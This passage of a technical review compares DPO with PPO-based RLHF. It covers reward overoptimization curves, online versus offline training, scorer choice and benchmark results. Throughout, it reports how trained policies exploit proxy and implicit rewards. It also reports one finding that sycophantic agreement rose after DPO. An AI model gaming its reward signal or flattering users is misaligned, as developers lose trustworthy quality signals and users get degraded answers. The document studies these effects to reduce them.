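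They optimized with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the initial policy grew. For PPO, the average gold score, measured from the initial policy's average, followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve for best-of-n was d(a − bd). Gao and colleagues chose that form from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

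The slope of the PPO curve is

R′(d) = a − b log d − b

The gold score peaks where this equals zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a/b = 3, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55. The curve is fairly flat near the peak. The policy keeps 92 percent of its maximum gain at twice that divergence and 61 percent at four times. The gain disappears at a divergence of about 403.

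Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a barely changed. If b falls by a quarter, raising a/b from 3 to 4, the peak moves from a divergence of 55 to 403 and the maximum gain doubles. Increasing the size of the policy had much less effect. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

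Adding a KL penalty to PPO made the policy stop sooner along the same curve, much as ending training early would, but did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 samples, a small proxy picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it picked an answer about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model, and doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

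### How far a given amount of data allows a policy to go

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score a policy could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of preference comparisons. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, √(log M) rises by only about 40 percent. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence at which optimization should stop grows in proportion to log M.

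The formula fit well, although log M without the square root fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues optimized with best-of-n and by reweighting samples to approximate the ideal RLHF policy, so they haven't tested the formula on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Their upper limit on improvement applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, so skipping the reward model can't avoid it. But the proof assumes that the comparisons give no information about the quality of responses outside the data. It therefore doesn't cover generalization to new responses, where explicit and implicit rewards differ most.

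### The same shape in direct methods

In their 2024 study of direct methods, Rafailov and colleagues used win rate instead of a gold score. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones, so each win rate has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points.

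Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When β was small, which limits divergence only loosely, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and their win rates then declined as the divergence kept rising. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC at the same setting and overoptimized less. A smaller check with Gemma 2 2B on conversations from HH-RLHF showed similar trends for DPO and SLiC, so the pattern isn't limited to Pythia or to summarization.

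The decline doesn't always begin so early. When Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO, win rates rose for the first few epochs before dropping sharply. They used β = 0.1 and trained only small add-on modules, about 1 percent of the parameters, which may have slowed the drift.

The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized much less, and hardly at all with IPO. Gao and colleagues found that policy size matters little, but that larger reward models overoptimize less. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Their findings are therefore compatible with the Pythia results if overoptimization depends on the size of the network that represents the reward.

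There is little evidence on how model size affects overoptimization. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues' results for two policy sizes, the Pythia comparison, and an earlier finding that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO curve to their win rates. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fit about as well as the PPO curve. Gao and colleagues found that quadratic shape for best-of-n, so the PPO curve's good fit is weak evidence that DPO behaves like PPO rather than best-of-n.

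### Length, accuracy and when to stop training

Direct methods can exaggerate annotators' preference for longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward is explained by response length alone. Length explained much more of it in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more in models that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one held close to the reference model, relies on simple features such as length.

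Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the model still overoptimized, possibly more than before. The penalty raised length-adjusted win rates, but at low KL divergence the model did worse than one trained with ordinary DPO. Length is therefore only one of the features that a direct method can exploit.

Developers can't tell from the usual training measures when the decline begins. Rafailov and colleagues found that the loss and the implicit reward's ranking accuracy both had little relationship with win rate. Barla and colleagues found that win rates kept improving after the loss on held-out pairs began to rise, so stopping DPO at the lowest loss gave a worse model than later checkpoints. To find the best checkpoint, a developer has to generate responses and have someone judge them.

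Explicit reward models have a similar problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies that distinguish a reward model's accuracy on fixed tests from the performance of a policy trained with it. RLHF gives developers an additional metric, the reward model's score for new responses, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments that score kept rising after quality had begun to fall.

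### Why similar curves don't show equal severity

The evidence shows that the overoptimization curves for DPO and RLHF have a similar shape, but not that the patterns are "identical," as Raheja and Pochhi describe them. Rafailov and colleagues trained no RLHF policy, and they measured quality by win rate, whereas Gao and colleagues used an average gold score. A win rate can't exceed 100 percent and depends on the summaries used for comparison, while an average gold score has no fixed maximum, so a 10-point drop in win rate can't be converted into a drop in gold score.

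Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, came closer to the original design by using a gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the trained policies. With β = 0.01, DPO's performance peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined.

| | Gao and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
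|---|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Reddit summaries | Reddit summaries |
| Who chose the preferred response | Gold reward model | People | Gold reward model |
| Optimization | PPO or best-of-n against a proxy | DPO, IPO and SLiC | DPO and modified versions |
| Measure of quality | Average gold score | GPT-4 win rate | Gold model's win rate |
| Policy parameters | 1.2 and 6 billion | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | 3 billion |

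Nguyen and colleagues confirm that direct methods overoptimize even when the labels and the final judgments come from the same source. But they didn't run RLHF on this task either. They rely on earlier work for their claim that direct methods are more prone to overoptimization than RLHF, including Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training at matched KL divergence.

The choice of judge can also change the result. In another experiment, on HH-RLHF, Nguyen and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. This raised its win rate from 81.8 to 83.9 percent with a reward model as the judge, but lowered it from 71.1 to 58.0 percent with GPT-4 as the judge.

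KL divergence isn't a common scale for different methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, even with the same proxy reward model. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples corresponds to a divergence of only 5.9 nats. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting quality. If DPO and RLHF reach their best quality at different divergences, that alone doesn't show which one makes better use of the preference data.

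The causes may also differ. In RLHF, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in performance under direct methods largely to many policies having the same loss.

They also suggest a mechanism that links the decline to β. A DPO-trained model's token probabilities imply a value for every continuation of a partial response, including those that never appear in the data. The value of the partial response is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(value/β) over its continuations, weighted by the reference model. Suppose two continuations are equally likely under the reference model and both are worth 0, but the trained model's probabilities imply a value of 1 for one of them. The partial response then gets a value of 0.62 when β = 1 and 0.93 when β = 0.1, so more of the error carries over to earlier tokens when β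 is smaller.

This may explain why a loose KL limit is risky, but not why direct methods would do worse than RLHF, because the optimal RLHF policy depends on β through the same formula. A reward model that overrates a continuation by 1 would cause the same error.

### Making reward models harder to exploit

An explicit reward model can be improved without changing how the policy trains. One common approach is to train several reward models and lower a response's score when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the main ways of combining the scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

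combined reward = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

Here E is the average over the reward models. Suppose three models give a response scores of 2, 2 and −1. When β is very large, the formula gives their mean, 1. With β = 1 it gives about 0, and as β approaches zero it gives the lowest score, −1. Another common rule, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, approximates the formula. For β = 1, with a multiple of one half, this rule also gives 0.

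The main weakness of the approach is that if all three models wrongly give a bad response a score of 2, every version of the formula leaves the score at 2. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even reward models with different pretraining share some failures, so combining them doesn't eliminate the problem. It also cites an earlier study in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their errors, probably because they all started from the same language model.

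Using several reward models also takes more computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less computation by sharing most of the network between the models or averaging their parameters into a single model.

Developers can also collect new judgments on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up. With k equal rounds, the curve becomes

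R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Under the formula, k rounds of retraining make the maximum gain k times as large and place it k times as far from the initial policy. Four rounds would quadruple the maximum gain, which seems too optimistic, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when k is large. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work in which retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round added less than the one before.

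### Making direct losses more robust

A direct method has no separate reward model to fix, so remedies for overoptimization change the loss or combine several policies. Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimization happens because the data contain too little information or because algorithms use that information badly. The guarantees for their method, χPO, support the second explanation, at least when the data cover a good policy.

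In Nguyen and colleagues' summarization test with β = 0.01, χPO was the only existing remedy that avoided overoptimization. DPO with a supervised loss and DPO with a length penalty both got worse.

In their own method, Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the current policy's probability of writing both responses divided by the reference model's probability of doing so, and they cap large ratios. Without the cap, the weighted loss on stored pairs has the same average as the loss on new pairs sampled from the policy, provided the two models can produce the same responses.

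In practice, the weighting works more like early stopping. If training has lowered the log-probabilities of the two responses by 5 and 15, the weight is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and the pair no longer affects the policy. In the summarization experiments, training effectively stopped at a KL divergence of about 30, and win rates stayed level or kept improving. The weighting limits further drift but adds no information about the responses that gained probability.

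No method was best on every test. On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge, the weighted method had the highest win rate at 74.0 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for DPO and 67.2 percent for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO had the highest win rate at 6.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for the weighted method and 5.8 percent for DPO.

*Suan* adds a separate term to the loss that pulls the probabilities of both stored responses toward their values under the reference model. The pull grows with the distance but levels off, so it can't overwhelm the preference term. In tests on Llama 3.1, the quality of DPO's text collapsed at β = 0.01, and changing β had no predictable effect on how far the model drifted from the reference. With the new loss, raising β consistently kept the model closer to the reference, and performance was stable across the range tested.

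Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, combines several policies. It prevented the late decline when it used at least two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models and at least three for Llama 8B. It also performed well on Yi-34B, which is much larger than the models in the other direct-method experiments.

Barla and colleagues used an approximation that combines the policies one token at a time, because exact sampling was slow. The exact method draws a response from one policy and usually rejects it if another policy gives it a low probability. As training continued, it rejected almost every response. The policies had therefore moved probability to different responses, as PEPO assumes, although small disagreements on each token also add up over a long response.

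## Separating the effect of fresh samples from the effect of a reward model

Typical comparisons of PPO with offline DPO change both the source of the responses and the scorer, but some experiments change only one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss for online and offline training. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied the age of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the training responses. The table sorts these experiments and three earlier ones by response source and scorer. "Fresh" includes responses that the policy writes between rounds of training.

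| What scores the responses | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's original labeler | Offline DPO or IPO in Swamy and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and Zhang | The baseline policy in Tang and colleagues |
| An implicit reward | One version of preference distillation in Zhang | Iterative DPO in Lin and colleagues |
| An explicit reward model | Preference distillation in Zhang; shuffled online data in Tang and colleagues; offline DPO on chat in Lanchantin and colleagues | Online training in Swamy and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues; iterative DPO in Lin and colleagues and Zhang; online DPO and GRPO on chat in Lanchantin and colleagues |
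| An automatic checker | Offline DPO on mathematics in Lanchantin and colleagues | Online DPO and GRPO on mathematics in Lanchantin and colleagues |

Within a study, the source of the responses varies across a row and the scorer varies down a column. Comparisons between studies are less reliable because their models, datasets and judges differ.

### Online and offline training with the same loss

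Tang and colleagues used preference data for summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, and relabeled all the pairs with a gold preference model of 11 billion parameters. They trained the offline policy directly on these labels with the IPO loss. For online training, they first trained a proxy preference model on the same labels. The policy then generated pairs of responses, the proxy chose the better one in each pair, and the IPO loss updated the policy. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. To measure quality, they used the gold model to compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline, which they had trained online with the gold model as the scorer.

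Under both kinds of training, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four tasks, with the largest leads on summarization and helpfulness. Comparing the peaks doesn't require treating KL divergence as a common scale. Poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap, since they covered a range of learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting. However, that setting came partly from earlier tuning on summarization.

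Online training also uses many responses missing from the stored dataset, so its advantage could come from better coverage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, but when they were shuffled, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

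This is strong evidence that the freshness of samples matters in itself. Both runs used the same responses, the same loss and the same labels from an explicit preference model. They differed only in whether the policy trained on each response at a time when it was likely to generate that response.

Higher-quality stored responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs of responses from the final online policy. It was only slightly better than the starting model, even though the policy that generated the responses had a high win rate. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

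A possible reason is that the starting model almost never writes responses like those of the final policy. Suppose it gives each of two excellent responses a probability of one in a million. Training could make one ten times as likely and the other a tenth as likely. This would greatly change the margin and improve the loss, but both responses would still be too rare to affect what the policy writes. The policy's usual responses would get better only if the training generalized to them.

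Tang and colleagues also tested whether some policies write better responses because they rank responses more accurately. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of the stored pairs correctly. Online policies ranked about 50 percent or fewer correctly, yet wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relationship with win rate. An online policy trains on pairs of responses it has just written, so its training doesn't require it to rank older pairs from other sources.

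The proxy's accuracy still matters because the proxy supplies the online labels. On responses from the online run, the proxy was more accurate than either policy, though less so as the policy moved away from the stored data. The proxy also had an advantage over an ordinary reward model because it could read both responses together.

How much the order of the data mattered depended on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a loss that raises the probability of the preferred response and never directly lowers the probability of the other. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most tasks, but training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. Old responses may therefore hurt performance mainly when the loss directly lowers their probability.

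The gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary offline and online training closed more slowly. In much larger models, the order of the responses might matter less than which responses the data contain.

### When fresh responses help most

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh responses help most when the reference model rarely writes the best ones. They trained language models on artificial rewards based on length. One reward favored the shortest possible responses, which the reference model rarely wrote. Another favored responses near the dataset's average length, which it often wrote.

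To vary the age of the responses, they kept each PPO update at 64 responses but sampled up to 256 at a time. With the larger samples, the policy had changed before it trained on the last responses. This slowed learning when the goal was short responses but made little difference when the goal was average length. Fresh responses helped even more when they also skewed the preference data toward lengths that the reference model rarely wrote.

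They saw a similar pattern in a toy problem with ten-token responses and an exactly known reward. That problem used no reward model, so the benefit of fresh responses can't come from a reward model's ability to generalize. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) reports a comparable result in protein structure prediction, where an oracle scores the samples. With a budget of 1,000 oracle calls, online DPO reached a mean structural similarity score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. With 100 calls, the difference was negligible. The experiment covered a single protein, so it is weak evidence about language models.

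Tajwar and colleagues also studied the effect of lowering the probability of bad responses, which they call a negative gradient. PPO and DPO both do this, while supervised training on preferred responses doesn't. DPO beat supervised training when the goal was short responses and did about as well when the goal was average length. It also beat supervised training on two general preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

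Their explanation is that supervised training pushes up the probability of every good response in the data, so probability moves slowly. Pushing down the probability of bad responses can concentrate it on a few good ones much faster, although some of it may go to responses outside the data.

Fresh sampling and the negative gradient worked best together. When the goal was short responses, online DPO learned faster than offline DPO or PPO and ended with better results. Online DPO and PPO both used an explicit reward model here, so the difference between them can't be due to the reward model. Tajwar and colleagues don't conclude that online DPO will always beat PPO.

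*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that responses from other sources can be more effective for DPO than fresh ones, depending on how far the model's preference training has progressed. This is plausible early in training, when a weak model may not yet write any response worth reinforcing.

### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat and mathematics. For chat, they took real user prompts from the WildChat dataset and used an explicit reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to pick the best and worst of several responses to form each pair. For mathematics, they used a program called Math-Verify to check answers to problems from the NuminaMath dataset against reference answers, then paired a correct response with an incorrect one. They skipped problems where the responses were all correct or all incorrect.

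A separate copy of the model wrote the training responses. In offline DPO, this copy remained the starting model. Online DPO updated it after every training step, and semi-online DPO updated it after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The scorer stayed the same. The experiment also included online GRPO. The table gives accuracy on two sets of math problems and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard.

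| Training | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

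Online DPO and GRPO both used fresh responses and the same scorer. Their losses differ, but neither method did better on every test. Offline and online DPO have the same loss, yet online DPO scored 5.0 points higher on Math500 and 23.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's loss, with its implicit reward, therefore doesn't explain why offline DPO did worse in this experiment. A policy trained through an implicit reward can match one trained by reinforcement learning if a reliable scorer keeps judging its new responses.

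On chat, using a reward model without fresh responses produced much less improvement than online DPO. Offline DPO learned from pairs chosen by the reward model Athene-RM-8B, but achieved only about a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. On mathematics, the program checked stored and fresh answers in the same way, so a reward model can't explain the gap between offline and online DPO.

Sampling may not be the only difference, though. In some configurations, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model whenever they updated the copy that wrote the responses. This weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the starting model, which could contribute to the online results. Responses to chat prompts also grew longer during online and semi-online training, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores and the policy learned to produce them. Lanchantin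 and colleagues limited this effect by choosing checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward, and the benchmark scores partly correct for length.

The semi-online results matter in practice because the policy can generate many responses in parallel between updates. On mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step. Chat training was unstable at that interval, perhaps because 100 steps covered the 1,000 prompts about three times. Updating every 5 steps gave an Arena-Hard score of 49.8, close to the fully online result.

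Lanchantin and colleagues also tried changing the loss for mathematics. Adding a supervised term for the preferred response did not help, and they note that the probability of preferred responses had not fallen much. Using every combination of correct and incorrect responses, instead of one pair per problem, made no substantial difference, and neither did combining the DPO and GRPO losses.

### Changing the scorer

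The scorer matters too, and Lin and colleagues tested its effect directly with iterative DPO. They first trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback. The policy then wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new set, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the training pair. One version used scores from the explicit reward model and the other used the DPO policy's implicit reward, with everything else the same.

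| Stage | Win rate with explicit reward model (%) | Win rate with implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| After offline DPO | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| After the first iteration | 13.56 | 11.02 |
| After the second iteration | 13.86 | 11.13 |

Two iterations raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 points with the explicit reward model but only 1.0 with the implicit reward. So new responses helped little unless a better reward model scored them. The experiment used one small model, and Lin and colleagues report no error bars for it, so the 1.0-point gain could be noise.

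In the first iteration, the implicit reward has to rank responses that the same policy just wrote. Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies could do this significantly better than chance. But self-scoring can sometimes be useful, since Swamy and colleagues' DPO-trained model picked better summaries from its own output.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) offers further evidence that the scorer matters. Online DPO did substantially worse when a weak language model labeled the policy's responses than when a dedicated reward model did, although both scorers had about half a billion parameters. However, the same weak model labeled stored responses effectively. The paper suggests that a scorer may need continual updates as the policy changes.

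Zhang changed how responses were scored but kept the same stored responses. The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and about 4,700 training prompts from HH-RLHF. A gold reward model labeled the response pairs and judged the results. An explicit preference model learned from these pairs, then estimated the probability that each response would win. The policy trained offline on a mixture of the original labels and these probabilities. For instance, if the explicit model gives the labeled winner only a 60 percent chance, the policy learns a weaker preference than it would from the label alone.

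| Training | Average win rate (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| Offline training with the explicit model's probabilities | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three iterations | 72.7 | 2.67 |

Using an explicit reward model's preference probabilities as soft labels closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. Probabilities from an implicit reward worked less well. Softening every label by the same amount gave lower win rates than ordinary DPO, so the benefit came from what the explicit model had learned about particular pairs.

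The other half of the gap could come from fresh responses, but iterative DPO also chose its pairs from eight candidates per prompt, which made the contrast within each pair clearer. The result doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, because Zhang's dataset was small and its labels were noisy, so an explicit reward model had more room to improve on the original labels.

Zhang also tested the effect of a bad scorer by flipping a share of the training labels. With 30 percent flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4 to 49.1 percent. With 45 percent flipped, the labels carried little information and the explicit reward model became unreliable. Offline DPO fell to 37.6 percent and iterative DPO to 11.3 percent, far below the starting model. Repeated training on fresh responses had reinforced the scorer's mistakes.

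### How current pipelines combine the methods

Developers of open models often use both direct training and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of current post-training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a model's technical report, describes one pass of offline DPO with a length-normalized implicit reward, performed after distillation. The model's training also alternates reinforcement learning with short rounds of supervised fine-tuning, because continuous reinforcement learning became unstable.

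*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model families Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. OLMo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs labeled by a simple heuristic, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The DPO stage can therefore teach preferences that no program can check, while the reinforcement learning stage uses fresh responses on tasks with checkable answers.

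A later stage doesn't necessarily correct the problems of an earlier one. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. A program that checks answers doesn't directly measure sycophancy in ordinary conversation, so fresh responses can't fix it unless the scorer also penalizes it. The labels also mattered, since training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training only on the heuristic ones.

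Developers can also use a reward model and an automatic checker in the same training run. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this with online DPO, using Athene-RM-8B for chat prompts and Math-Verify for mathematics.

| Training tasks | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |
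| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |

Training on chat alone made the model worse at mathematics, even with fresh responses and an explicit reward model. Training on both tasks together kept nearly all the improvement in mathematics. The order of separate training stages also mattered, because chat training after mathematics training erased the earlier gain. The two-task runs could train for up to ten times as many steps, so their higher chat scores may partly reflect longer training.

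*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent tasks with checkable results. Other developers avoid online training because of its cost. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers sample a batch of responses from the model before DPO and mix them with responses from other models.

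Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained a web research agent entirely offline. Their 8-billion-parameter model first learned from example searches, then generated its own attempts. A language model scored these attempts to produce about 21,000 pairs for DPO. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese, DPO raised the model's score from 24.2 to 26.6. WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5. In a separate trial, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

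The agents differ in their training data and starting models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of offline training. Other agents' scores in the same comparison changed by very different amounts with reinforcement learning. The 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, while the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

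## How the trained models compare on tasks, safety and new domains

Comparisons of finished models usually test whole training recipes, so they can show which recipe worked better but not why. PPO did better in the main comparisons from 2024, but later studies have found that the ranking changes with the task, model size and data.

### Dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues, who built the counterexample with a zero-probability response, also compared PPO and DPO on real tasks. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 to compare the responses. GPT-4 chose PPO's response in 42 percent of cases and DPO's in 30 percent, and rated the rest as ties. Against iterative DPO, which used a reward model to label preferences, PPO won 36 percent of comparisons and lost 28 percent.

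The safety comparison used SafeRLHF's separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The preferred response was the more helpful one when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Evaluation models not used in training then scored the results. A helpfulness score of zero means a model is as helpful as Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
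|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5 | 1.69 |

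DPO did badly when it started from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses differ from those in SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning on SafeRLHF first reduced this mismatch and raised the share of safe responses by 16 percentage points. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised that share further but made the model much less helpful, probably because those pairs held most of the information about helpfulness. PPO worked despite the original mismatch. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but remained far less helpful, even though it used newly generated responses and a reward model.

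The largest differences were in programming contests. The table shows results for Code Llama 34B. For APPS, it gives the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContest, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

| Training | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, competition (%) | CodeContest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
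| Offline DPO | not run | not run | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO with basic settings | 18.0 | 1.1 | not reported |
| PPO with improved settings | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After one pass through the data, the offline DPO model often produced meaningless code snippets. Test cases supplied both the reward for PPO and the labels for iterative DPO, so a reward model can't explain PPO's lead. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO on mathematics, so the result also doesn't show that DPO's loss is unsuited to tasks with checkable answers.

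Changing PPO's settings moved it from the worst result on APPS to the best. With basic settings, it scored 18.0 percent on the introductory problems, 16 points below iterative DPO. Normalizing the advantages within each batch raised the score to 38.1 percent, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4. On dialogue, the same changes raised the score given by an outside reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718.

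### Identical preference data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, whose reward model was trained on the same pairs. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks. On average, PPO scored higher than DPO by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's for each dataset.

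| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

Coding is the only one of these four categories in which PPO led on every dataset. PPO's safety advantage came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, and without that dataset it would be slightly behind DPO. Training on Chatbot Arena made both models less safe, probably because its users often preferred more toxic answers. The safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, so PPO picked up less of that preference. Most of PPO's reasoning advantage also came from a single dataset, Nectar.

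The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across the datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, the overall average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, while PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points. That lead includes any benefit PPO got from training on fresh responses.

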